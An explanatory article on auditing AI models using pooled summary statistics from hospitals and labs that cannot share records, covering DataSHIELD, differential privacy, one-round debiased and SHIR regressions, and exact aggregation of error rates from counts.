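# Evaluating an AI model from pooled summary statistics when hospitals and labs cannot share their data

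## Who holds the data, who asks the questions, and what may be shared

Testing an AI model means running it on records whose right answers are already known and counting its mistakes. For a medical model, the records belong to patients and are held by many separate hospitals. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, gives medical records as a classic example of data that are hard to centralise: there may be many patients in total, but each health system holds only its own share of the records, and cost, privacy and regulation keep them from being combined. Companies that build AI models hold similar data in logs of what people asked and what the model answered.

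When hospitals and labs cannot share their records, each can test the model on its own records and release only summary statistics for someone outside to combine. A summary statistic is a number or table computed from many records, such as a count or a mean.

*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that a model trained on one institution's data may perform worse at others because equipment and procedures differ, even when the biology is the same. It argues that testing existing models on each site's own data, and reporting the differences between sites, costs less than training new models across institutions and may be more valuable. This is a judgement about priorities rather than a measured result, but it explains why testing deserves attention separately from training.

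### What each party wants to hide

The model owner is the company or research group that built the model. It usually wants to keep its code and weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) from competitors. The sites are the hospitals or AI labs that hold confidential records. The auditor is a third party, such as a regulator or a university group, that wants to know how the model performs but is not allowed to see the records. According to the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand, hospitals and developers want independent evidence of performance but are cautious about handing over datasets or proprietary code.

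Sites have their own interests to protect as well as their patients' privacy. In *PDA in Action*, a guide to multi-hospital studies, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat hospital privacy separately from patient privacy. In a project that ranks hospitals, they let the coordinating centre see all the results but let each hospital see only its own rank. An audit of an AI model raises the same concern, because a poor result at one hospital may reflect on the hospital as well as the model. Researchers may also want to keep control of their data. In *DataSHIELD*, Gaye, Marcon and colleagues (2014) observed that many of their colleagues will gladly share the information in their data but hesitate to hand over the data, because they would lose control of something they spent years building.

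Auditors also keep their test questions secret, because a company that has seen them can train its model on them (Beers and Toner, 2025). *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested a model supplied by the AI company Anthropic. The institute never saw the model's weights and Anthropic never saw the biology questions, because both were held in an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose owner cannot read what runs inside. The run took under two hours. The model (GPT-2) and the questions were both public, so the trial demonstrated the procedure without putting any real secret at risk.

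The same party can also own the model and hold the data. In an earlier pilot that Beers and Toner recount, the video platform Dailymotion owned the recommendation algorithm under study and held the viewing data. Outside researchers wrote their code against mock data, and Dailymotion, which could have refused the question, reviewed the code and let it run on the real data. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

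### A fixed model at three hospitals

In an invented example, three hospitals test an alert model that reads a patient's record and either flags the patient for a disease or does not. The model is not retrained during the test. The hospitals later learn from the diagnosis which patients had the disease (cases) and which did not (non-cases).

| Hospital | Cases | Cases flagged | Non-cases | Non-cases flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error rate |
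|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 200 | 120 | 3,800 | 380 | 60% | 90% | 11.5% |
| C | 50 | 40 | 950 | 190 | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, which is 900 of 1,000 at hospital A. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag, which is 760 of 950 at hospital C. The error rate is the number of missed cases plus false alarms, divided by the number of patients. Hospital B has 80 missed cases and 380 false alarms among 4,000 patients, so its error rate is 11.5%.

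The model has similar error rates at A and B, but it misses 40% of the cases at B and only 10% at A. Cases make up 5% of B's patients, so the missed cases add little to B's error rate. A model that never raised an alert would have an error rate of 5% at B, less than half the actual model's rate.

Each percentage in the table describes the patients a hospital happened to see, but an auditor normally wants to know about a wider group. The target quantity is the number an estimate is meant to approach, such as the model's sensitivity among all future patients with the disease at hospital B. An estimate can differ from it because of bias or chance. Bias is a systematic gap that more data of the same kind would not close. If B had recorded only severe cases, and the model caught those more easily, 60% would be too high however many severe cases B collected. The standard error measures the typical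 size of the error due to chance. For a proportion *p* computed from *n* independent records, it is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so four times as many records would halve it. The standard error is 3.5 percentage points for B's sensitivity and 5.7 for C's, which is based on only 50 cases.

Many models produce a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly drawn case scores higher than a randomly drawn non-case. If two cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-cases score 0.5 and 0.1, the case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5. Real values can be close to 0.5. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports two AUCs at clinics that took no part in the training: 0.597 for a model trained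 across 50 sites without moving their records, and 0.613 for one trained on centralised data.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them will be cases. The AUC does not measure calibration, since halving every predicted risk ruins the calibration but leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The Brier score depends on both order and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case, so lower is better. For a prediction of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the patient is a case and 0.64 if not.

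### How DataSHIELD works

Epidemiologists were working with records they could not move well before the current interest in auditing AI. In *DataSHIELD*, Wolfson, Wallace and colleagues (2010) described a conflict between two public goods. Science gains from analysing individual records from many studies as one large data set, but consent forms and privacy law often forbid this, for reasons the researchers considered entirely valid. They named their proposed solution for "data aggregation through anonymous summary-statistics from harmonized individual-level databases". The 2010 paper was conceptual, but by 2014 Gaye and colleagues described working software. A European consortium was using it to study people who are obese but free of the usual metabolic complications, combining ten studies because no single study had enough of them.

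The analyst works at a single analysis computer, and each site has a data computer behind its own firewall. Before any analysis, the sites must harmonise their records so that a column labelled "diabetes" means the same thing everywhere; the software does not do this. The analyst then logs in and sends a command. Every data computer runs it on its own records in parallel and returns a summary statistic if the result passes the site's disclosure filters. The analysis computer then combines the statistics it receives.

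Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also titled *DataSHIELD*, divide the commands into two types. An "assign" command creates something on the site's server and returns only a status message. An "aggregate" command returns a statistic. To count the alert model's errors, an analyst could use an assign command to create a column marking every patient for whom alert and diagnosis disagree, then an aggregate command to tabulate it. The analyst could not display the column itself, because DataSHIELD has no equivalent of a print command.

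The software is widely used. Avraam and colleagues count more than 20 packages contributed by its community and name a dozen projects that rely on it. *The International Psychosis Epidemiology Consortium Virtual Databank* (2025) describes a recent installation for cohorts of people with psychosis. Most of this work concerns diseases and their causes, but *dsBinVal* (Schalk, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a package for validating predictive models. The package covers calibration, the Brier score and the ROC curve, from which the AUC is calculated.

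DataSHIELD assumes "honest-but-curious" parties, who follow the procedure faithfully even if they try to learn more than they should from what they receive (Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues, 2026, *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD*). This assumption matters for an audit because an AI lab that supplies figures about its own product may have a reason to misreport them, while research partners in an obesity study have little reason to do so.

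Svennblad and colleagues add that the privacy protection rests on organisational safeguards and controlled release, without the formal guarantee of differential privacy. That guarantee requires random noise in the released result, enough that the result hardly depends on whether any one person's record was used. Formally, a procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record and for any set *S* of possible results,

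$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose hospital B wants to release its count of 80 missed cases. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric, sharply peaked curve) with scale 1 gives ε = 1 and δ = 0. The published count is typically off by one or two, and one patient's presence can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

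### One round or many

Some analyses are one-shot, meaning that each site sends its statistics only once. Gaye and colleagues show a table of body-mass classes from four studies, in which the lowest class held 2,453, 1,777, 539 and 972 people. The analysis computer added these counts to get 5,741, the same total that a central database would have given.

Logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several variables at once, has no such shortcut in general. DataSHIELD fits it by repeated improvement. The analysis computer sends out a first guess at the coefficients, β, often all zeros. Site *j* returns two things computed at that guess: a score vector *s<sub>j</sub>*, which gives the direction in which the coefficients should move to fit the site's records better, and an information matrix *I<sub>j</sub>*, which measures how sharply the fit changes around the guess. The analysis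 computer adds these up over the sites and updates:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}+\Big(\sum_j I_j\Big)^{-1}\sum_j s_j .$$

It sends the new coefficients back to the sites, and the cycle repeats until the coefficients stop changing. The result is the same as in a pooled analysis because the log-likelihood, which measures fit, is a sum over patients, and adding within each hospital first and then across hospitals gives the same total. Gaye and colleagues confirmed this on four studies whose data could also be physically pooled. All ten coefficients and their standard errors agreed to five decimal places.

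Repeated rounds of communication require more coordination between sites. Chen and colleagues call this communication the most time-intensive part of multi-site work, and Svennblad and colleagues note that the speed of each round depends largely on the slowest server. Automated servers can handle repeated rounds, but where staff must approve every release by hand, ten rounds could mean ten approvals at each hospital.

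Statisticians have therefore looked for regressions that need one round. In the simplest, which the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls one-shot averaging, every site fits its own regression and a central server averages the coefficients. A second round can improve on this: the server sends the average back, the sites compute slopes and curvatures at that point, and the server takes one updating step. One round is enough for an exact result when the sites send counts, or the sums of products that ordinary linear regression needs, because these add up exactly. Averaging logistic regressions does not remove any bias that the local fits share, however many sites take part. Some methods with few rounds have other requirements. Two that Svennblad and colleagues discuss, for data on the time until an event, need a lead centre with full access to its own patients' records, so an outside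 auditor, who has no patients, could not fill that role.

A one-shot design also fixes the questions in advance. Gaye and colleagues criticized conventional meta-analysis, which combines results that each study has already computed, because any analysis not planned at the start requires a new request. An auditor who wonders afterwards whether the alert model misses more women than men can find out only if the hospitals split their counts by sex. *High-Dimensional Statistics* adds that correcting for known patterns of missing or selected patients requires individual records, so nobody can do it later from the summaries alone.

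### Fitting a model and testing a finished one

Much of the literature on data that stay in place concerns federated learning, in which sites jointly train a model by exchanging updates to its weights. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that runs AI benchmarks, distinguishes this from federated evaluation, in which a fully trained model is sent from site to site and only the test results come back. Its platform for medical models is MedPerf. According to *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (2023), evaluation metrics generally carry orders of magnitude less information than the weight updates used in training, and the test needs no active network connection. This lowers the risk to patients, but the model owner takes on some risk because its model is sent to other people's computers.

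The three-hospital example is an evaluation, and counts are enough to fill in its table. Regression becomes useful again when the auditor wants to know which patients the alert model fails. The auditor can code every case as 1 if the model missed it and 0 if not, then regress that outcome on age, sex, other diagnoses and whatever else the records contain. The alert model stays fixed while the sites jointly fit a second, much simpler model of its errors.

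Hospital records may supply hundreds of such variables, but cases are scarce. By default, DataSHIELD blocks a regression if it has more coefficients than 33% of the number of records at a site. This limit would allow 66 coefficients for the 200 cases at hospital B and 16 for the 50 at hospital C.

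## Combining debiased regressions from several sites in one round

An auditor who regresses the alert model's misses on hundreds of hospital variables needs a method that can pick out the few that matter. The usual choice is the lasso, which finds the coefficients β that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert y-X\beta\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{p}|\beta_i| .$$

Here *y* lists the outcomes of *n* patients, and *X* is a table with a row for each patient and a column for each of *p* variables. The first term measures how badly the predictions fit. The second penalizes the size of the coefficients, at a rate λ that the analyst chooses. The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso might keep only ten of 500 variables. A miss is a yes-or-no outcome, which requires the logistic version of the lasso, but the squared-error version has the same kind of bias and simpler algebra.

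### Why averaging lassos fails

The penalty that removes useless variables also shrinks the coefficients of useful ones. With a single variable, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, the lasso moves the ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ. If the true coefficient is 0.30 and λ is 0.05, the lasso gives about 0.25 on average.

Suppose each of *K* sites fits its own lasso, with the same bias *b* and the same variance *v*. The chance errors are independent and partly cancel in the average, but every site errs by *b* in the same direction. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

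$$b^2+\frac{v}{K}.$$

With a bias of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10 per site, *b*² is 0.0025 and *v* is 0.01.

| Sites | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) | Typical error without the bias | 95% intervals that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 92% |
| 25 | 0.0029 | 0.054 | 0.020 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.0026 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.1% |

Pooling 25 sites cuts the standard error to a fifth but only halves the typical error, which never falls below 0.05 however many sites join. As sites join, the confidence intervals become less likely to contain the true value of 0.30, because they narrow around 0.25.

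Lee, Liu and colleagues (2015) note in *Communication-Efficient Sparse Regression* that the same holds with many variables, where an average of lassos has an error of the same order as one site's lasso. In their simulations, the average was much less accurate than a lasso fitted to all the records together. Sites could reduce the bias by choosing a smaller λ, but when there are more variables than records, a weak penalty lets many chance associations into the model.

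### Adding back what the penalty removed

In an ordinary least-squares fit, the residuals (outcomes minus predictions) are uncorrelated with every variable. A lasso fit leaves some correlation behind. For each variable with a nonzero coefficient, the average product of variable and residual is exactly λ in size, because at that point the gain in fit from a larger coefficient no longer exceeds the penalty. The debiased lasso uses this leftover correlation to correct the coefficients:

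$$\hat\beta^{d}=\hat\beta+\hat\Theta\,\frac{1}{n}X^{\top}(y-X\hat\beta).$$

The first term, β̂, is the lasso estimate. The bracket contains the residuals, and multiplying them by *X*<sup>⊤</sup>/*n* gives each variable's leftover correlation with them. The matrix Θ̂ turns those correlations into changes in the coefficients. It is an approximate inverse of Σ̂ = *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X*/*n*, the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the squared-error loss. Θ̂ matters when variables are related. If older patients tend to have more diagnoses, some of the leftover correlation with age is due to the number of diagnoses, and Θ̂ divides it between the two.

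In the one-variable example, Σ̂ and Θ̂ are both 1 and the leftover correlation is 0.05, so the correction raises the estimate from 0.25 back to 0.30. When there are plenty of records and Σ̂ has an exact inverse, the formula gives the ordinary least-squares estimate. The formula has the same form as DataSHIELD's update for logistic regression, except that it starts from the lasso and takes only one step.

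Putting the true model, *y* = *X*β\* + ε, into the formula shows what error remains:

$$\hat\beta^{d}-\beta^{*}=\hat\Theta\,\frac{1}{n}X^{\top}\varepsilon+\big(I-\hat\Theta\hat\Sigma\big)\big(\hat\beta-\beta^{*}\big).$$

The first term is noise that averages to zero, so combining sites reduces it. The second term is the remaining bias, which is a product of two errors. One arises because Θ̂ is only an approximate inverse, and Lee and colleagues bound it at order √(log *p*/*n*). The other is the lasso's own error, which is of order *s*√(log *p*/*n*) when *s* of the true coefficients are nonzero. Their product is of order *s* log *p*/*n*. Quadrupling the number of records halves the noise but cuts this bound on the bias to a quarter, so the bias is negligible at a large enough site.

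Debiasing increases the variance and takes a lot of computation. With more variables than records, Σ̂ has no inverse, so the site has to construct Θ̂ row by row. *Distributed Sparse Linear Regression under Communication Constraints* (Fonseca and Nadler, 2023) uses a common method that regresses each variable on all the others with another lasso, so 500 variables require 500 extra lassos. But unlike plain lasso coefficients, debiased coefficients approximately follow a normal distribution, so analysts can compute confidence intervals and run tests. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) reviews the version of debiasing that Javanmard and Montanari published in 2014 and replicates part of their simulations.

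### One list of coefficients from each site

The one-shot estimator of Lee and colleagues is the average of the debiased lassos. Each site sends its *p* corrected coefficients once, and a central computer averages them. With *n* records at each of *K* sites and *N* = *nK* in total, the largest error in any coefficient is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{N}}+\frac{s\log p}{n}.$$

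The first term is the error of a lasso fitted to all *N* records. The second is the remaining bias, which depends on the number of records at each site, *n*. The average matches the pooled lasso only if the second term is no larger than the first, which requires *n* to be at least of order *K s*² log *p*. This requirement rises with *K* because adding sites reduces the noise but not the bias.

With 500 variables, five of which matter, *K s*² log *p* is about 470 records per site for three sites and about 3,900 for 25 sites. These are rough scales, not cut-offs, because the theory omits a constant factor. In a regression of missed cases, only cases count as records. Hospital A has 1,000 cases, but B has only 200 and C only 50.

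Lee and colleagues checked the limit by splitting a fixed number of simulated records among more and more machines. The error stayed close to that of the pooled lasso up to a certain number of machines and then grew. They also found that nearly all the averaged coefficients are slightly different from zero, so the average no longer gives a short list of variables. Setting the small coefficients to zero restored the list and reduced the total error across coefficients tenfold or more.

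Battey, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Estimation and Inference with Statistical Guarantees*, studied the same kind of average and added hypothesis tests. For estimation, they allow about √*N*/(*s*√log *p*) sites, which is equivalent to the limit of Lee and colleagues. For testing, the number of sites must be well below √*N*/(*s* log *p*), a bound about two and a half times smaller when there are 500 variables. A test compares a coefficient with its standard error, so a bias too small to affect the overall accuracy can still produce false findings. An auditor checking whether the alert model misses more women than men needs a test, so the stricter limit applies.

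The average may not be the best estimate, even when it is as accurate as theory allows. In a scheme by Fonseca and Nadler, each machine sends only the positions of its few largest debiased coefficients, and the centre selects the variables that the most machines listed. A second round then estimates only those coefficients. In simulations, this gave a smaller mean squared error than the one-shot average, with far less communication, unless the effects were very weak.

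These papers were written for large data sets split at random among machines, so the data on each machine differ only by chance. Data from different hospitals usually differ in other ways too.

### SHIR: one round when the sites differ

*Individual Data Protected Integrative Regression Analysis of High-dimensional Heterogeneous Data* (Cai, Liu and Xia, 2019) introduces data-Shielding High-dimensional Integrative Regression (SHIR), a method for sites with different patients and different coefficients. SHIR assumes that few variables matter and that the sites' coefficients are similar but not necessarily equal.

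Each site *j* begins by fitting a lasso to its own records. It chooses the penalty by cross-validation, which tries out candidate values on records left out of the fit. At the lasso solution β̂<sub>*j*</sub> the site computes the gradient ∇*L<sub>j</sub>* and the Hessian *H<sub>j</sub>* of its loss, which are the slopes and curvatures of the misfit. It then sends its sample size *n<sub>j</sub>*, the Hessian, and an adjusted gradient

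$$g_j=H_j\hat\beta_j-\nabla L_j(\hat\beta_j).$$

The adjustment replaces debiasing. In the one-variable example, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient is minus the leftover correlation, or −0.05, so *g* is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The summary no longer contains the shrinkage, and each site needs to run only one lasso because it doesn't have to construct Θ̂.

The central computer then finds the coefficients for all the sites together by minimising

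$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} n_j\big(\beta_j^{\top}H_j\beta_j-2\beta_j^{\top}g_j\big)+\lambda\,\rho(\beta).$$

Apart from constants, each bracket is a quadratic approximation to one site's loss near its lasso solution. For linear regression the loss is already quadratic, so the approximation is exact and the answer is the same as from pooled records with the same penalty. For logistic regression the approximation is good only near the site's lasso solution, so a site with too few records for a reasonable lasso fit will send a poor summary.

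The penalty ρ lets the coefficients differ between sites. SHIR writes the coefficient of variable *i* at site *j* as an average μ<sub>*i*</sub> plus a departure α<sub>*ij*</sub>, with departures that sum to zero over the sites. If the coefficient of age is 0.5 at hospital A, 0.1 at B and 0.3 at C, the average is 0.3 and the departures are 0.2, −0.2 and 0. The penalty is

$$\rho(\beta)=\sum_i|\mu_i|+\lambda_g\sum_i\sqrt{\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^2}.$$

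The square root groups a variable's departures, so they are either all zero or generally all nonzero. A variable can therefore have no effect anywhere, the same effect everywhere, or effects that differ between sites. The central computer cannot choose λ and λ<sub>*g*</sub> by cross-validation because it has no records. Cai and colleagues instead use the Bayesian information criterion, a score that balances fit against the number of coefficients and needs only the summaries.

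#### When SHIR matches pooled records

The benchmark for SHIR is the same penalised regression fitted to the pooled records. Cai and colleagues prove that the extra error from using summaries becomes negligible in large samples if the sites are of similar size and the number of relevant variables *s* is much smaller than

$$\frac{\sqrt{N(\log p+K)}}{B\,K\log p},$$

where *B* is a bound on the values of the variables. When more variables matter, the estimates still approach the true coefficients under milder conditions, but the summaries may cost some accuracy.

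The same analysis explains why SHIR can be more accurate than an average of debiased lassos. The average has an extra error that grows as each variable is related to more of the others, because a denser Θ̂ is harder to estimate. Hospital variables such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory tests are often closely related. SHIR also gives more weight to sites whose records are more informative about a coefficient, while a simple average weights all sites equally.

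The simulations, which used four or eight sites with 400 records each and between 100 and 1,500 variables, agree with the theory. SHIR's errors were about 2% to 7% higher than those of the pooled regression, and the debiased average's errors were 20% to 42% higher than SHIR's. Both SHIR and the pooled regression found more than 91% of the relevant variables when the effects were strong, and more than 74% when they were weak.

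#### The test on coronary artery disease

Cai and colleagues also used SHIR to build a model that recognises coronary artery disease from health records. Clinicians had reviewed patients' charts and recorded who had the disease in four cohorts: 172 people with type 2 diabetes, 230 with inflammatory bowel disease, 105 with multiple sclerosis and 760 with rheumatoid arthritis. The 533 candidate variables included diagnosis codes, prescriptions and phrases that software had extracted from doctors' notes. Cai and colleagues fitted the model on half of each cohort and tested it on the other half.

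| Cohort tested | SHIR, AUC | Comparison method | Its AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) | Average of debiased lassos | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) | Sparse meta-analysis | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.93 (0.88–0.97) | Lasso on this cohort alone | 0.90 (0.84–0.95) |
| Type 2 diabetes | about 0.95 | Lasso on this cohort alone | about 0.90 |

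The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Sparse meta-analysis is an older method that screens the variables first, then combines unpenalised local fits. The local lasso produced no useful model for multiple sclerosis, where it had only about 50 patients to learn from. SHIR set every departure to zero, so all four cohorts shared one set of coefficients but had separate intercepts.

This is good evidence that a small site can improve its model by using information from larger ones. It is weaker evidence that SHIR matches pooling, because the comparison did not include a model fitted to the pooled records. Support for that claim comes from the theory and the simulations. The condition on *s* is also doubtful here. With about 630 training records, four cohorts and 533 variables, the expression above is roughly 3 even if *B* is 1, and *s* should be much smaller than that. Cai and colleagues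 acknowledge that their assumption may be somewhat strong for this example. The earlier study they built on took its cohorts from a single health system, so the agreement between cohorts may not extend to hospitals that keep records differently.

SHIR also requires each site to send much more data. With 533 variables, the Hessian has about 142,000 distinct entries, three times as many numbers as the diabetes training records contain. Sending that much detail may disclose information about patients.

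SHIR gives no confidence intervals or tests, because the central penalty shrinks the final coefficients again. *Integrative High Dimensional Multiple Testing with Heterogeneity under Data Sharing Constraints* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) provides tests but requires another round of communication. The centre sends its joint estimate back to the sites, which compute new summaries at that estimate. The centre then debiases the estimate and tests whether each variable has an effect at any site, while limiting the share of false discoveries among the variables it reports.

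### Sharing gradients over several rounds

Other methods need fewer records at each site but more rounds. Jordan, Lee and Yang (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Statistical Inference*, replace the loss over all sites with a surrogate that one lead site can compute. From a starting estimate β̄, every site sends its gradient at that point, which is only *p* numbers. The lead site then minimises

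$$\tilde L(\beta)=L_1(\beta)-\beta^{\top}\big(\nabla L_1(\bar\beta)-\nabla L(\bar\beta)\big),$$

where *L*<sub>1</sub> is its own loss and *L* is the average loss over all sites. The correction gives the surrogate the slope of the full loss at β̄, while its curvature comes from the lead site's records alone. Statisticians call this a surrogate likelihood, because the usual loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood. For a regression with many variables, the lead site adds a lasso penalty.

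The lead site can send out the new estimate and repeat the process. Jordan and colleagues find that two or three rounds are usually enough to match a pooled analysis. They also report that for nonlinear models, simple averaging over about ten sites was only slightly better than using one site's records.

Wang, Kolar and colleagues (2016) developed the lasso version independently in *Efficient Distributed Learning with Sparsity*. If every site has at least order *K s*² log *p* records, one round of gradients matches the accuracy of the debiased average with far less computation. With more rounds, each site needs only order *s*² log *p* records, regardless of the number of sites, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of *K*. For 500 variables of which five matter, the lower requirement is about 155 records per site, compared with 3,900 for a one-shot average over 25 sites.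 Hospital B's 200 cases might be enough, but Hospital C's 50 would be too few.

The saving depends on the sites being alike. According to *Heterogeneity-aware and communication-efficient distributed statistical inference* (2019), the lead site's curvature can be used for every site only if all the records come from the same distribution. If the lead hospital treats mostly elderly patients, its curvature may be wrong for a children's hospital. In *A review of distributed statistical inference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) add that good results require a suitable lead machine, and they describe a later version with an extra term that relaxes this requirement.

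| Method | What each site sends | Rounds | Records needed per site | Can coefficients differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of debiased lassos (Lee and colleagues) | *p* coefficients | 1 | order *K s*² log *p* | No |
| SHIR (Cai and colleagues) | Sample size, Hessian, adjusted gradient | 1 | more as *s*, *K* or *p* grows | Yes |
| Repeated gradients (Wang and colleagues) | *p* slopes per round | order log *K* | order *s*² log *p* | No |

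Medical researchers use "one-shot" more loosely than statisticians do. *ODACH* describes a method for time-to-event data in which sites send local estimates, receive their weighted average from the lead site, and then send gradients and Hessians. *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm* calls a similar procedure one-shot because its two rounds are not repeated. *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space*, a review of the health literature, found 37 papers on distributed regression, more than in any other category. The methods consistently gave estimates close to those from pooled data.

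### Results from 2025 and 2026

Alsulaimawi (2026), in *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression*, proves that one round is enough for ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and so shrinks them without setting any to zero. Each site sends two sets of sums, *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*X* and *X*<sup>⊤</sup>*y*, and the server computes the pooled solution with one matrix inversion, if the sites' data together cover all combinations of the variables. In experiments on synthetic data, this matched the accuracy of the standard repeated-averaging method with up to 38 times less communication. The result exactly equals the pooled ridge estimate, but that estimate is itself biased by shrinkage, and the method does not extend to nonlinear models in general.

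*Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) likewise rebuilds the pooled likelihood from one set of summaries, for models in which each site has its own random intercept. The method adds noise for differential privacy because summaries from sites with few patients can leak individual data. In simulations with many sites, moderate noise reduced accuracy only slightly. With few sites and very strong privacy, the standard errors became unstable, which would be a serious problem for an audit of three hospitals.

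When an exact estimate is not possible, a single correction can approximate it. *Scalable and Communication-Efficient Varying Coefficient Mixed Effect Models* (2025) proves that a one-step estimator approaches the fully iterated one as the number of sites grows. According to the paper, this result concerns larger collections of data and does not imply that splitting a fixed data set more finely helps. The method in *Efficient Semiparametric Inference for Distributed Data with Blockwise Missingness* (2025) handles sites that lack whole groups of variables, such as a hospital that never orders a certain test, and requires a single exchange in each direction.

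*Time-to-Event Modeling with Pseudo-Observations in Federated Settings* (2025) considers networks in which most sites share an effect and a few differ from it. Its debiased estimator keeps large differences from the shared effect and shrinks small ones towards zero. In simulations, it had the lowest error whenever some sites really differed, and was slightly less accurate than a single common estimate when none did.

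*Efficient Federated Estimation and Inference for High-Dimensional Tail Index Regression* (2026) develops confidence intervals for each site's own coefficients in models of extreme values. In large samples, its joint estimate performs like one computed with the relevant variables known in advance. Such results usually require every real effect to be large enough to detect. Battey and colleagues point out that debiased estimators do not require this, which is an advantage if the alert model has many small weaknesses.

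### The four premises

These guarantees all concern how far an estimate computed from summaries is from the true coefficients or from the result of a pooled analysis. They depend on four premises, and the summaries may look normal even when a premise is false.

The quantity being estimated must be the same, or at least similar, at every site. Lee and colleagues assume that all sites share one set of true coefficients. If age has a coefficient of 0.5 at one hospital and 0.1 at another, their average of 0.3 describes neither, however precisely the auditor estimates it. SHIR relaxes this assumption but still relies on similarity between sites for its accuracy. Random-effects pooling instead makes an assumption about how the sites vary.

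Each site's summary must be nearly unbiased for that site. Debiasing achieves this only if the site has enough records for the number of relevant variables, which nobody knows beforehand. A hospital with 50 cases can run the procedure and return 500 plausible coefficients that still contain much of the original bias. An auditor can at least ask how many cases each site has before choosing a method, and leave out variables that have no bearing on the question.

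The records must represent the patients and the outcome that the auditor is asking about, because debiasing corrects only for the lasso's penalty. If all 25 hospitals record only the severe cases, or enter a diagnosis mainly when the alert has prompted a test, their data share an error that behaves like *b* in the formula *b*² + *v*/*K*. Pooling the raw records would not remove this error, so even an estimate that matches the pooled analysis perfectly would still contain it.

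Finally, the sites must run the agreed computation on the agreed records and report the results truthfully. If one of 25 sites adds 1.0 to a coefficient, the average moves by 0.04, which is twice the standard error in the earlier example. In SHIR, a site can also increase its influence by overstating its sample size. Gao and colleagues describe taking the median of the sites' estimates, which limits the damage from a few sites with poor data. The median cannot help when most sites have the same reason to misreport, or when an AI lab is the only site that holds the records.

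## Which performance measures can be rebuilt from site totals

The assumption that local summaries are nearly unbiased is much easier to meet when the auditor only measures how often a finished model errs. Nobody fits a model during the test, so there is no shrinkage to correct, and for many measures the auditor only has to add up the sites' totals.

### Error rates

An error rate is an average over patients. Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the alert model is wrong about patient *i* and 0 if it is right. For *N* patients at *K* hospitals,

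$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i=\frac{E_1+E_2+\dots+E_K}{n_1+n_2+\dots+n_K},$$

where *E<sub>j</sub>* is the number of errors among the *n<sub>j</sub>* patients at hospital *j*. The two sides differ only in the order of the addition, so the hospitals' counts give exactly the same answer as the pooled records.

In the three-hospital example, the model missed 100 cases at A, 80 at B and 10 at C, and it raised 900, 380 and 190 false alarms. That makes 1,660 errors among 15,000 patients, an error rate of 11.1%. The model flagged 1,060 of the 1,250 cases, so its pooled sensitivity is 0.848.

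| Measure | Totals | Result from totals | Plain average of the hospitals' percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1,060 of 1,250 cases | 84.8% | 76.7% |
| Specificity | 12,280 of 13,750 non-cases | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| Error rate | 1,660 of 15,000 patients | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| Precision | 1,060 of 2,530 alerts | 41.9% | 30.5% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, confirm that accuracy, precision and sensitivity are exact for a fixed classifier when the sites sum their counts without adding noise.

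The last column shows why hospitals should send counts rather than percentages. A plain average gives the 50 cases at C as much weight as the 1,000 at A. A correct average weights sensitivity by cases, specificity by non-cases and precision by alerts. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, is 0.56 when calculated from the totals, but the three hospitals' own F1 scores average 0.42.

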